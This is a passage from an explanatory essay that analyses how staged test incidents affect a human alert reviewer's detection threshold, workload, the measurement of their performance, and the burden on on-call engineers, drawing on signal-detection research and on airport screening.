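The reviewer is equally skilled in all three cases. Without tests, the reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by dismissing nearly everything, including most real incidents.

Instead of running 20 tests a week, the employer could tell the reviewer that a missed incident is about 1,000 times as bad as a false escalation. In theory, this should lower the reviewer's threshold for escalating by as much. But the evidence that payoffs shift people's thresholds is mixed, and reviewers, like airport screeners, may need to see incidents before they adjust.

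Real reviewers would probably gain less than the table suggests. In a 40-hour week, 20 tests is one every two hours, and 2 tests is one every 20 hours. The sonar experiments found a benefit with signals as rare as one an hour, so both rates fall outside that evidence, and 2 a week is much further outside it. The reviewer might also learn to recognise the staged incidents and stay cautious about everything else.

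The tests also take up the reviewer's time. With 200 alerts in 40 hours, the reviewer has 12 minutes for each. Two tests a week make almost no difference, but 20 cut this to just under 11 minutes. Going from 2 tests to 20 raises detection by 28 percentage points but also adds about 109 false escalations a year. Leaving aside the reviewer's extra work, that is worthwhile if missing a real incident is more than about 390 times as bad as a false escalation.

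More frequent tests also let the employer measure the reviewer's performance sooner. In Gan and Gan's illustration, 100 cases with errors and 100 without give an estimate of d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. An employer that stages 2 incidents a week would need nearly a year to collect 100, and one that stages 20 a week would need five weeks. Without tests, collecting 100 real incidents would take a century.

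The tests could do more harm to whoever the reviewer calls. In a year with 20 tests a week, the reviewer would escalate about 800 staged incidents, 122 false alarms and at most one real incident. If all of these went to an on-call engineer, about 87 per cent would be tests, and the engineer would soon assume that the next call was a test too. The software should reveal a test as soon as the reviewer escalates it, before it alerts anyone else, as airport software does.
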